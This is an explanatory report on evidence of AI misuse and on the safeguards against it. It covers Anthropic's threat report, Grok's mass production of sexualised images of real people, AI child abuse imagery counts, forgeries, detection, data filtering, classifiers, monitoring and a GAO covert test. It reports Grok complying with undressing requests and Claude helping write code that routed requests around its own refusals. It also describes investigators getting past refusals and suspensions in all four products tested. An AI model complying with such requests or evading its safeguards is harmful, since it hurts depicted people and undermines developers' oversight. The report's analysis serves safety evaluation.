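- Microsoft described the Russian group's method of attacking hotel guests in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report. The US government had earlier linked Midnight Blizzard, the group that Anthropic's attribution points to, to Russia's foreign intelligence service, as Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) notes.
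- All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed who was involved in the radio operation.
- In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a commercial surveillance product, based on a leaked brochure, that closely resembles one that Anthropic later found a user building.

This evidence is stronger for the groups' existence and methods than for Claude's part in them. Microsoft detected the attacks on hotel networks, but only Anthropic could see how much of the work Claude had done. There is no comparable outside confirmation of what Claude contributed to the naval handbooks, the Yemeni rocket, the drone swarm, the Taiwan software or the Malian platform.

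Anthropic has reasons to publish alarming cases. They make the company look vigilant, and in the distillation chapter it accuses seven Chinese competitors of misconduct. But the report also includes details that embarrass Anthropic. Claude helped write the code that routed requests around its own refusals, and in one surveillance case it complied over many sessions without any safeguard stopping it. A company inventing cases to advertise itself would be unlikely to include these details, which makes it more likely that the events happened roughly as described. The details can't confirm who was behind the events.

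The claim that the model made a large difference is harder to support. Anthropic says it tries to judge uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it has no comparison group, and nobody knows what the Yemeni engineers would have achieved with textbooks and another model.

David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sees the report as moving the debate from hypothetical misuse to documented attempts. In the non-profit's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, he sensibly warns against both dismissing the findings and overreacting to them. He is also encouraged that Anthropic detected and disrupted the examples, but this is weak evidence of good safeguards because a developer can only report the misuse it detects. The chikungunya platform and the Malian system also show that a disruption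 may change little.

### What developers don't see

No developer has published an estimate of how much misuse it misses. In principle, outside investigators could help produce one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer finds 40 harmful operations on its service, and outsiders working separately find 20 on the same service, 8 of which the developer also found. The developer has then caught 40% of the outsiders' cases. If that rate holds generally, its 40 cases imply a total of about 100. A known weakness of this method is that careful criminals hide from both kinds of investigator, so the true total would probably be higher. A tip from one side to the other, as in the Central African case, also makes the calculation unreliable. Even so, a rough estimate would be more useful than another list of cases.

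The estimate would still cover only one company's service. According to Axios, Klein observed that some users moved to open-source models once Anthropic's safeguards or bans had caused them enough trouble. No developer can monitor a model running on a user's own computer, so nobody writes threat reports about its misuse. If Anthropic finds fewer cases next year, misuse may have fallen, or the people responsible may have moved to such models.

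Anthropic accidentally saw some of what people ask other companies' models. It found that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, had secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 in one ten-day period. One customer, probably connected with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data on a single person, from an archive covering hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The customer thought Kimi was doing the analysis. DeepSeek had also forwarded requests, from engineers who were building a police tool to compare people's movements with their records. Misuse of this kind would normally not appear in any published report. These attributions are also Anthropic's, and a few examples can't show how common such requests are.

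Small, private misuse is also very hard to detect, even on a service that a developer watches closely. The operations in Anthropic's report ran for weeks or involved many accounts, which gave investigators patterns to trace, whereas the man looking for his former partner uploads one photograph and types three words. All of the report's surveillance cases involve governments, their contractors or commercial spyware vendors, but this doesn't show that men like him are rare.

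## Recorded harm from generated and altered images

People who make fake images usually want somebody to see them, so this misuse is easier to count than a private search for a former partner. The evidence is mostly counts, surveys and the records of regulators and courts.

An image-editing model takes a photograph and a plain instruction, such as "make it snow", and returns an altered copy in seconds. Faking a photo convincingly used to take time and skill with editing software. Apps that undress people in photographs removed the need for skill, but using one still took several steps. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, list four: getting the tool, uploading a picture of the target, making the fake in private and posting it somewhere else. The chatbot Grok reduced these to one on the social network X, where a user could reply to a stranger's photo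 with a short request and Grok would post the altered version in the same thread.

### The Grok episode

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI introduced a "spicy mode" for adult content on the website of its chatbot, Grok. Image editing became available to all users in December. On New Year's Eve, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests soared. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

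AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) notes that simple, direct requests were enough, so users did not have to trick the model. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), an earlier report from the same European non-profit, found that 95% of messages mentioning Grok were replies to other posts, and that the person replying had almost never written the original post.

On 8 January, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. A week later, it said it would no longer let anyone use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. These limits had some effect. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to under 10% by mid-January. But the limits didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where people make images in private that outsiders can't sample.

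### How many images there were

Several outside groups tried to measure the episode as it happened. Bouchaud collected 20,000 of Grok's images from the last week of December and used a Google model to describe each one. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) gives a 24-hour count by Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people). Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images through two AI models, one to find women and one to classify whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a research and campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images and scaled up the result.

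| Count | Period | What qualified | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal clothing | 53% of the sample |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, some in swimwear | 65%, or 3 million |
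| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | A sexual image of a real person, requested and produced | About 3% of conversations with an image |

The estimates of 1.8 million and 3 million images differ mainly because they use different definitions. Conger and colleagues counted only women and aimed to be conservative, whereas the CCDH included men and children and counted underwear and swimwear as revealing. The CCDH also covered two more days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the CCDH found 12,995 hits in a sample of 20,000 and scaled that up to the full set of about 4.6 million images. A sample that large gives a margin of error of only about 30,000 images either way, so chance explains very little of the gap.

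The uncertainty is larger for children, because the CCDH found only 101 sexualised images of them. Scaling up gives an estimate of 23,338, with a range of about 19,000 to 28,000 from sampling error alone. Bouchaud's slightly earlier sample gives a much lower figure. The Google model classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger, but most of these were not sexual. After a manual check, 30 remained, showing young women or girls in minimal clothing. Applying that rate to all 4.6 million images gives about 7,000. Both estimates imply that thousands of such images appeared on a mainstream social network in under two weeks.

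None of these early counts established whether the people shown had consented. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the CCDH didn't examine the original photographs or the requests. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of incidents, nonetheless calls all three million "non-consensual". Other accounts changed "sexualised" to "sexually explicit", a term that doesn't cover images of people in bikinis. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, although 23,000 was the middle of a range and the CCDH's definition was broader than those in most criminal laws. Given how people used Grok, the great majority of the altered images of women were probably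 made without consent, but nobody has measured the share.

Fontana and colleagues collected two million public conversations with Grok and examined the 50,041 in which it had made an image they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 in which a user had asked for a sexual image of a real person and Grok had complied. About 1,500 remained after human annotation, so relying on the model alone would have overstated the number of cases by about three quarters.

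The 3% can't be compared directly with the CCDH's 65%, because it covers a period after the restrictions and uses a much stricter definition. It may also be too low. The study excluded another 1,436 conversations because their images were no longer available, and users or X were presumably more likely to delete abusive images than harmless ones. If every missing image had been abusive, the rate would be 5.7%.

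About 23% of the targets were private individuals, while celebrities and people who post online for a living each made up roughly another quarter. Across all targets, 81% appeared to be women or girls.

Nobody knows how many different people were targeted during the January peak. One user can ask for ten versions of the same photograph, and Bouchaud found several abusive requests under a single girl's post. Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos of only 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Image counts also overstate the number of perpetrators. CIR's *Grok’d*, an analysis of posts from 7 January, found that a few prolific accounts were responsible for a substantial part of the abuse.

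### What regulators and courts have established

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation the same day. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open in October with no findings. Ofcom has narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content, for which it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom can't investigate the standalone Grok service for making illegal images, because the Online Safety Act doesn't cover that. Outsiders can't sample the standalone service either.

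The European Commission's investigation was also still pending in early December, when an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Vergnolle examined the three annual risk reports that X filed under EU law and found that none assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item".

Virginia and Oregon sued X and related companies on 23 November. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) quotes Virginia's attorney general as saying that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature". The company replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that explicit images of real people made without their consent have no place on X or in Grok. The courts haven't tested either account, but the company's description of users finding ways to misuse the tool is odd, because the tool did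 what they plainly asked for.

### Abuse images of children

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material online, has the longest-running public count of AI-generated abuse images. It identified 6,310 such images in the first half of 2026 and 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The 40% in the title compares six months with twelve, and the monthly average was 2.8 times as high in 2026 as in 2025.

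The year 2025 was also an unusual baseline. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) counted 8,029 AI images and videos for that year, up 14%, which implies about 7,040 in 2024. Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, according to IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (2026), so the number of still images must have fallen by about a third.

Counting reports instead of files gives another trend. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives 491 reports containing such material in 2025, up from 193. One report can contain a single image or hundreds. Depending on the measure, AI abuse material rose that year by 14%, by 154% or 265-fold, while still images became rarer.

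All these figures depend on what people report and what analysts look for, so more searching produces higher numbers even if the amount online stays the same. Copies also make the figures harder to interpret. Software can recognise an identical file by its digital fingerprint, but cropping or re-saving the file changes an ordinary fingerprint, and a generator can produce a hundred slight variations of one scene. Counting every version makes sense for a team that has to remove them all, but the total is a much weaker guide to how many children or offenders are involved.

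These problems affect the severity figures less. Jacques (2026) reports in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online* that 65% of the AI videos fell into the most serious category in UK law, compared with 43% of other abuse videos. Many of the AI videos show real, recognisable victims. Investigators also find it increasingly hard to tell AI material from photographs, which could lead them to search for a child who doesn't exist or dismiss evidence of a real one.

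Children can report sexual images through a British service called Report Remove. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that the child believed someone had faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* points out that these include images made with ordinary photo editing as well as AI. By the end of June, the IWF had confirmed suspected fakes as illegal abuse material in 268 reports, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. This confirmation does not show how the images were made.

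### What surveys add

The true number of victims must be far higher than the few hundred reports, since to make a report a child has to discover the image, know about the service and be willing to use it. Surveys reach people who never reported.

In early 2026, UNICEF, the child protection network ECPAT and Interpol published survey results from 11 countries. Scaling up from samples, they estimated that at least 1.2 million children had had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the previous year. In some of the countries, this had happened to one child in 25. In the United States, the non-profit Thorn surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in late 2024, and about 6% said someone had made a deepfake nude of them. Thorn asked about any time in the respondent's life, not just the previous year, so the two surveys don't measure the same thing.

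The broadest survey of adults, by Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), covered more than 16,000 people in ten countries. In it, 2.2% of respondents said someone had created, shared or threatened to share sexual deepfakes of them, and 1.8% admitted doing this to someone else. Such abuse is probably more common now, because the survey was done before a large social network let users edit images by typing a single sentence.

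Careless answers easily distort surveys of rare events. Suppose every real victim answers yes, and 1% of everybody else also ticks yes by mistake. A result of 2.2% would then mean a true rate of only 1.2%. Undercounting is at least as likely here, because many victims don't know that a fake exists, for example when the person who made it kept it on his own phone.

Victims who know about the images may find that reporting them achieves nothing. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of X by Qiwei and colleagues (2024), in which reports of non-consensual sexual images led to no removals in three weeks, while copyright complaints about such images led to quick removal. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says that X also blocked research on the problem by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch.

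### Receipts, identity documents and video calls

A forged document causes harm only if it convinces someone, unlike a sexual deepfake, which harms its victim even if everyone knows it is fake. Successful forgeries go undetected until an audit, if they are detected at all, so most of the available numbers come from companies that sell forgery detection.

AppZen, which checks expense claims for employers, said that AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents it caught in September 2025, compared with none a year earlier. The figure covers only AppZen's customers and depends on its software correctly identifying AI images. It also doesn't show that fraud increased, since some of the employees who submitted AI-generated receipts might otherwise have altered real ones.

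Estimates for identity documents have similar weaknesses. The identity company Entrust reported that digital forgeries rose 244% in 2024, but "digital" covers any forgery made on a computer, including with ordinary editing software. In a better-documented case from early 2024, Joseph Cox, a reporter for the news site 404 Media, used an image of a fake British passport from a service called OnlyFake to pass the identity check at the cryptocurrency exchange OKX. OnlyFake advertised its use of neural networks, though outsiders could not tell how much they contributed. The test shows that one exchange's check could fail, but it does not measure how often criminals get through.

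The best-known case of impersonation on a video call happened in Hong Kong in early 2024. An employee of the engineering firm Arup joined a call with what looked like the company's finance chief and several colleagues, all of them fake, and then made 15 transfers totaling about \$25 million. The police and the company confirmed the fraud. The police believed that the criminals had prepared the video in advance from public recordings, so the case is weaker evidence for live impersonation than most retellings suggest.

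The consultancy Deloitte's widely quoted figure of \$40 billion in US fraud losses from generative AI by 2027 is a forecast covering every kind of fraud that AI might assist, so it can't be added to confirmed losses.

Scam advertisements also use impersonation. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had produced billions of impressions in the EU. Some used AI-generated or manipulated images of public figures who supposedly got rich from an investment. The totals cover all scam advertisements, and the Commission gives no separate number for those made with AI. An impression is one showing of an advertisement, so the same people may have seen the same scams many times. Meta can still contest the finding.

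### False pictures of war

During the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the fact-checking team BBC Verify found that the three most viewed fake videos had over 100 million views combined. Some widely shared fakes in that conflict were clips from video games or earlier events and involved no AI. In May 2025, during the clashes between India and Pakistan, a deepfake showed a Pakistani military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft, and several Indian news outlets reported it as real.

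View counts are only a rough measure of exposure. They include repeat views and views from automated accounts and people who watched because they had heard the clip was fake. They don't show how many viewers believed the clip or did anything as a result.

Satellite images are a more worrying target, because journalists often use them to check other claims and most readers don't know what a damaged radar station looks like from above. In March 2026, the news agency AFP reported on a picture that the *Tehran Times* had posted as proof that Iran had destroyed American radar equipment in Qatar. Researchers found that someone had used AI to alter an older Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain. One clue was a row of cars parked in exactly the same positions in both images.

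That clue was available only because the original image was public. An editor who can't find an original has to look for another satellite's picture of the same place, which may take days to arrive or may not be for sale during a war. Confirmed cases show that this kind of forgery happens, but no one has counted them systematically.

### Telling real images from generated ones

People are poor at recognising fakes by eye. Diel and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found an average accuracy of 55.5% across images, video, audio and text, and 53% for images alone, where guessing would give 50%. In Microsoft's 2025 online quiz *Real or Not*, about 12,500 people got 62% of 287,000 judgements right. Both results involve older generators than those in use now. Practice doesn't solve the problem. In IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, analysts who look at such material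 every day say that the "overly polished" look they used to rely on was no longer a dependable sign in 2025.

Detection software often does very well on the collections its developers use and much worse on what people share. The benchmark *Deepfake-Eval-2024* includes fakes that circulated on social media and other sites in 2024. It scores detectors by how often they rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real item. Leading open-source detectors scored 45% lower on images and 50% lower on video than they had on earlier benchmarks. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts, who have far more time per image than content moderators do.

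Detectors partly learn the traces that particular generators leave, so they can fail on images from a new generator. Platforms also compress uploaded pictures, which can destroy those traces.

Editing makes it less clear what counts as an AI image, because most of an altered photograph may be genuine. Even using AI to remove a lamp post makes a photograph "AI-edited". A perfect detector would flag both that photograph and a doctored picture of an airbase, without showing which edit mattered. It would also pass an authentic photograph with a false caption. Watermarks and signed records can help establish where an image came from, but someone still has to check the claim it is used to support. For a suspicious receipt, for example, the bank statement is usually better evidence than anything in the picture.

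## Safeguards in the model and the service

A model's developer can act before someone posts a fake image or copies a database, both while training the model and when a request arrives. Afterwards, other people can only limit the damage. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey of developers' practices by the research organisation GovAI, describes two safeguards in the model itself (filtering the training data and training the model further afterwards) and two in the service around it (monitoring and access control).

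These safeguards apply to a request in a rough order. Filtering has limited the model's knowledge before the request arrives. Refusal training shapes how the model responds, classifiers check the request and the answer, and monitoring covers all of the account's activity. The developer uses identity checks to decide which users to exempt from some of the other restrictions.

### Filtering the training data

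A model can't pass on a fact it never learned, unless somebody supplies it. A developer can therefore remove documents on a dangerous subject from the training text before training starts.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch with and without filtering. Their filter searched for terms from a list of biological vocabulary and kept the roughly 92% of documents that contained too few of them to matter. The strictest version discarded the rest. In a milder version, a small language model reread some of the suspicious documents and restored the harmless ones. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

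O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had failed to learn with a standard set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that models could answer from the options alone and made a second version that didn't show the options. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On standard tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

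This is a very good result for a filter built mostly on a word list. But the models were small, text-only and much less capable than commercial ones, and the questions tested factual knowledge rather than the ability to help with a project. The finding that nothing else suffered covers only subjects outside biology, so a virology student might still notice a difference.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering worked here because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, which a developer can find and remove. They suggest that other researchers had less success in making models less toxic by removing toxic text because a general tendency, such as a willingness to be rude, doesn't depend on any particular document. Programming and vision are more like general tendencies in this respect, because a model learns them from enormous amounts of ordinary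 material. Developers also have a commercial reason not to remove these skills. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update to the scientific review led by Bengio, gives coding as an example of an ability that is very valuable to customers but also useful for cyberattacks.

Filtering also fails when the model gets the missing information from another source. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the models a passage that contained the answer, the filtered models could use it as well as the unfiltered one could. An agent with web search can often find such a passage itself. The researchers point out that a person could then find it too, so the model adds less. It may still save that person a lot of reading.

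Every filter makes mistakes, and Bengio and colleagues note that these are harder to avoid in a multilingual collection, where the same text may be harmful in one context and harmless in another. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents wastes good data. Its method instead filters individual tokens, the small pieces of text that models read. *Position* (2026) raises a political objection, arguing that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors, because a filter that can remove facts about pathogens can also remove facts about historical events.

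How long the effect of data filtering lasts depends on how easily someone can obtain the removed data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Larger protein models are much better at predicting what a mutation does to a protein. When the researchers removed all viral proteins from the training data, the models kept 99% of this improvement for other proteins but only 36% for viral ones (plausible range 13% to 60%). One family of viruses accounted for most of this loss, and for some others the filter made hardly any difference.

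Further training on the removed sequences restored the lost performance for about \$80 of computing. This matters mostly for open-weight models. Maiwald and colleagues calculate that the computing needed to undo O'Brien's filter would also cost less than \$100. But protein sequences are in public databases, while someone retraining a language model would need a good collection of text on the dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues used a collection from a project that cost over \$200,000. Filtering therefore protects best against knowledge that is narrow and hard to collect.

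### Refusals and partial answers

Refusal training changes how a model uses its knowledge without removing that knowledge. The developer writes rules about what the model may help with, trains the model on examples of good responses, and then trains it further by trial and error, rewarding responses that follow the rules.

Refusal training covers the widest range of misuse, because a model can apply a general rule to a request that nobody anticipated. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, scored 99.5% on one test of disguised requests to robots. Refusal training is much less effective against requests that look ordinary, such as the question about the walker's photograph.

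Filtering harmful material out of training data can make it harder to teach a model to refuse correctly, according to two studies cited in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. A plausible explanation is that a model that knows nothing about a dangerous substance may not recognise a question about it.

A refusal costs a legitimate user the entire answer, even if only one detail was dangerous. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an alternative that OpenAI used in GPT-5. Instead of training the model to guess the user's intention and then answer or refuse, OpenAI graded the answer itself. In simplified form, the reward is

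$$r = h \times s,$$

where $h$ is how helpful the answer is and $s$ is how safe it is, each between 0 and 1. The scores in this example are invented:

| Answer to a question about how a virus spreads | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full technical detail | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| General explanation without laboratory detail | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |

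The two scores are multiplied, so the model gains little from an answer that does well on only one of them. OpenAI found that GPT-5 was safer than its predecessor o3 on dual-use questions and considerably more helpful, and that its mistakes were less serious when it failed. The controlled experiments in the same paper point in the same direction and are better evidence for the method, because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways.

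Models do not always give partial answers safely or consistently. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on versions of the same task that differed only in whether the apparent intention was harmless, ambiguous or malicious. Models that looked safe on average often behaved inconsistently across the versions. Some changed their behaviour after a slight rewording, and some gave abstract answers that were still unsafe. Others identified the need to withhold something but failed to do so.

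Average scores can hide how often a model gets at least one version of a task wrong. Suppose a model responds correctly to 90% of the harmless versions, 90% of the ambiguous ones and 90% of the malicious ones. If its mistakes all fall on different tasks, it gets all three versions right for only 70% of the tasks.

A partial answer is also more useful for some skills than for others. In biology, a student can learn how a vaccine works without a laboratory protocol. In computer security, a model can explain a flaw and write a fix without writing an exploit. The explanation and fix are enough for most programmers, but not for a tester who has to prove to a maintainer that the flaw is real.

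When asked where a photograph was taken, the model could name the country but not the valley. That would be enough for a journalist who only wants to know whether a picture really comes from Syria, but it would not help a rescue team. Partial answers are least useful as a safeguard for drone software, because filling in the missing part of a program is an ordinary programming task that another model may complete.

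### Classifiers on requests and answers

A classifier doesn't depend on the model's own judgement. The developer can also update it when a new kind of misuse appears, without retraining the model.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares four designs, the oldest of which uses one classifier for requests and another for answers. The next uses a single classifier to read both together, which helps when neither looks harmful by itself. The third adds an initial classifier that needs less compute and sends only suspicious exchanges to the one that needs more.

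The version Anthropic chose for its live service makes the first stage cheaper still. It uses a linear probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the model produces internally while answering. Since the model has to compute those numbers anyway, the probe costs almost nothing. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the two stages, and the first stage passes on a fraction $f$ of exchanges, the average cost per exchange is

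$$c = c_1 + f c_2.$$

Suppose the second stage would add 50% to the cost of running the model if it read every exchange. If the probe passes on only one exchange in twenty, the second stage adds 2.5%. The probe can be oversensitive, because a false alarm leads only to a second check and the user never notices it.

Anthropic reports that this system refused about 0.05% of requests on live traffic and gave strong protection during more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it. If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, as in the earlier example, about 16% of its flags would be correct, up from just under 2% for the older Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic measured the refusal rate in the first week after release, so it doesn't show how the system performs once people have had time to adapt.

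The robustness figures also depend on which requests count as attempts to break the system. Anthropic measured how many serious weaknesses testers found per thousand requests, counting only requests from people who triggered the classifier more than 5% of the time. Some participants may have been using the testing programme for other purposes, and including their ordinary conversations would have made the system look harder to break than it was.

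Classifiers work best where harmful content looks different from everything else. Dangerous biology has its own vocabulary, and relatively few people need to discuss it in detail. For sexual images, the developer can check the finished picture as well as the request. Fake receipts are much harder to detect, because a forged receipt looks like any other picture of a receipt and may look the same as one made for a training manual. Misuse is also hard to detect when a model locates a photograph, because the only sensitive part of the answer is a place name.

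Weapons software is difficult for the same reason. A request that mentions warheads is easy to recognise, but the programs that did best in Anthropic's drone tests relied partly on methods that civilian engineers also use. Anthropic admits that the classifiers it added after finding weapons-related misuse will be imperfect, but argues that "it is better to implement something and iterate on it" than to do nothing about the risk. That seems right, provided the burden on other engineers is acceptable.

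Anthropic hasn't published how much weapons work the new classifiers catch or how many harmless requests they block, so outsiders can't tell whether the protection is worth the wrongly blocked requests. A useful test would include plenty of harmless drone projects, because a classifier that blocked every request containing the word "target" would score very well on weapons requests alone.

### Monitoring accounts over time

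Developers monitor accounts by recording conversations, using software to summarise or score them, and passing the most worrying accounts to human investigators. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has reported that commercial developers say they watch for improper use after releasing a model. One said it collects information on users who break its rules and blocks them from using its model.

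The main advantage of monitoring is that it can combine weak evidence. Suppose a buyer of restricted goods makes six ordinary-looking requests, such as for lists of foreign suppliers or help with customs forms, and each is three times as common among smugglers as among other traders. One request shows almost nothing, but together the six multiply the odds that the account belongs to a smuggler by $3^6$, or 729. If one account in 10,000 belongs to a smuggler, the probability that this one does rises to about 7%.

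That is enough to justify having an investigator look at the account, but far too little to justify a ban. The real figure would probably be lower because the six requests are not independent evidence. Someone who asks for foreign suppliers, for example, is likely to need customs forms as well.

Monitoring accounts over time is also well suited to detecting surveillance, because repeated requests can reveal a pattern. Summarising a stranger's posts is ordinary work for a researcher or a marketing firm, but an account that does it every day for a list of exiled activists is easy to recognise. Monitoring has no such pattern to detect when someone asks a single question about a photograph.

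Computer attacks leave long records, but an attack may be over before anyone reviews them. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through AISI's hardest practice network took 15.4 hours. A review the next day may help the victim or the police, but it won't prevent the intrusion. To stop attacks, monitoring needs a classifier that can interrupt a running session.

An account is also not always the right unit to monitor. Dozens of people may use the same account, as with the platform for life scientists that Anthropic banned, or a team may spread its work over nine accounts. Investigators can link accounts through payment details or shared files, but this takes time.

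Monitoring rarely interrupts legitimate users, but it reduces privacy for all of them. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal troubles and marriages, and a provider that keeps those conversations has records that thieves would like to steal and courts can demand. Developers can reduce the risk by deleting most records quickly and letting staff read only conversations that software has flagged. However, deleting records sooner makes it harder to detect someone who spreads misuse over a long period.

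No one has yet published a detection rate for account monitoring that can be compared with the test results for classifiers. A developer could measure one by hiring people to run realistic but harmless imitations of long misuse projects on its own service, then counting how many its investigators catch without being told about the test.

### Identity checks and tiered access

With tiered access to AI for computer security, a developer might let users with verified identities do routine testing, and give its strongest model, with few restrictions, to a few organisations it has vetted more closely.

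Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from general release because the model could quickly find and exploit serious software flaws. Only selected organisations could use it, and Anthropic later kept Mythos 5's full cyber ability out of the public Fable 5.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest another way to build the tiers, in which a provider could filter dangerous knowledge out of a model and then let trusted users connect it to a database containing that knowledge. A filtered model can still use information that somebody gives it, which is usually a weakness of filtering but would be useful here. Maiwald and colleagues describe research on a third method, which confines the knowledge to a small part of the model during training. The developer can then remove that part from the public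 version and keep it for trusted users, without training two models.

Tiered access suits security research particularly well, because a developer can check many defenders' employers, and those defenders can use early access to repair flaws. The 629 patches confirmed for open-source projects by the end of November are the best measured benefit of restricted access so far, although they don't measure how many attacks the restriction prevented. Estimating that would require knowing what attackers would have done with the model.

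Limiting access to a chosen group excludes some legitimate users. A volunteer who maintains an important program at weekends, a student or a freelance tester may have no employer to vouch for them. These people would often benefit most from a model that finds flaws, since they have no security team.

Restricting access also makes every approved account worth stealing. Suppose a developer approves 200 organisations and each has a 1% chance per year of letting an intruder use its access. The chance that this happens to at least one of them is

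$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 87\%.$$

The numbers are invented, but they show why a developer should keep monitoring users it has already approved. Monitoring them is much easier than monitoring the public, because with only 200 organisations, staff can learn what normal use looks like at each one.

Credentials are limited evidence that a user can be trusted with weapons software. A military research institute can easily prove that it employs engineers, so the developer still has to decide which employers and governments it trusts. Most hobbyists and film crews would fall outside any such list. No access tier makes sense for sexual images of people who haven't consented, because no qualification would make the request acceptable. In January, X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users, which made users easier to identify but didn't establish that the people in the pictures had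 agreed.

### A government test of four products

Tests of single safeguards don't show how well a product protects against a persistent person. To assess this, GAO covertly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in spring 2026 and described the test in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It randomly assigned two of the products to a scenario about a bombing and two to one about an attack on the electrical grid.

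All four produced plans that GAO considered feasible. Each plan included specific sites and took less than 12 hours to produce. One also made a map and another an image. The requests set off safeguards in every case, such as refusals, removal of content or suspension of the account, but the investigators got past them. The investigators checked parts of the plans with outside experts and through their own research and surveillance.

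GAO tested each product once and didn't say which result came from which product, so the results can't be used to rank the companies. But the investigators got past the safeguards in all four tests. If investigators like these succeeded less than 47% of the time on average, they would get four successes in a row less than 5% of the time. Getting past the safeguards was therefore probably not a matter of luck, at least for trained investigators with several hours to try.

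The test is weaker evidence of how much the products would help a real attacker. According to the summary page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information wasn't new, but the products put it together in hours instead of weeks or months. GAO didn't run a comparison group that had only a search engine, so the time saved is a judgement, not a measurement. An attacker with a feasible plan would still have to obtain the materials and carry out the plan without being caught.

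ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, told GAO that they continually test their systems and use several layers of protection. All four said they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. This is plausible because all four have released new models, but GAO hasn't published a repeat of its test to show whether the improvements are enough. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology and cybersecurity, told reporters that the technology "can be dangerous" in its current state.

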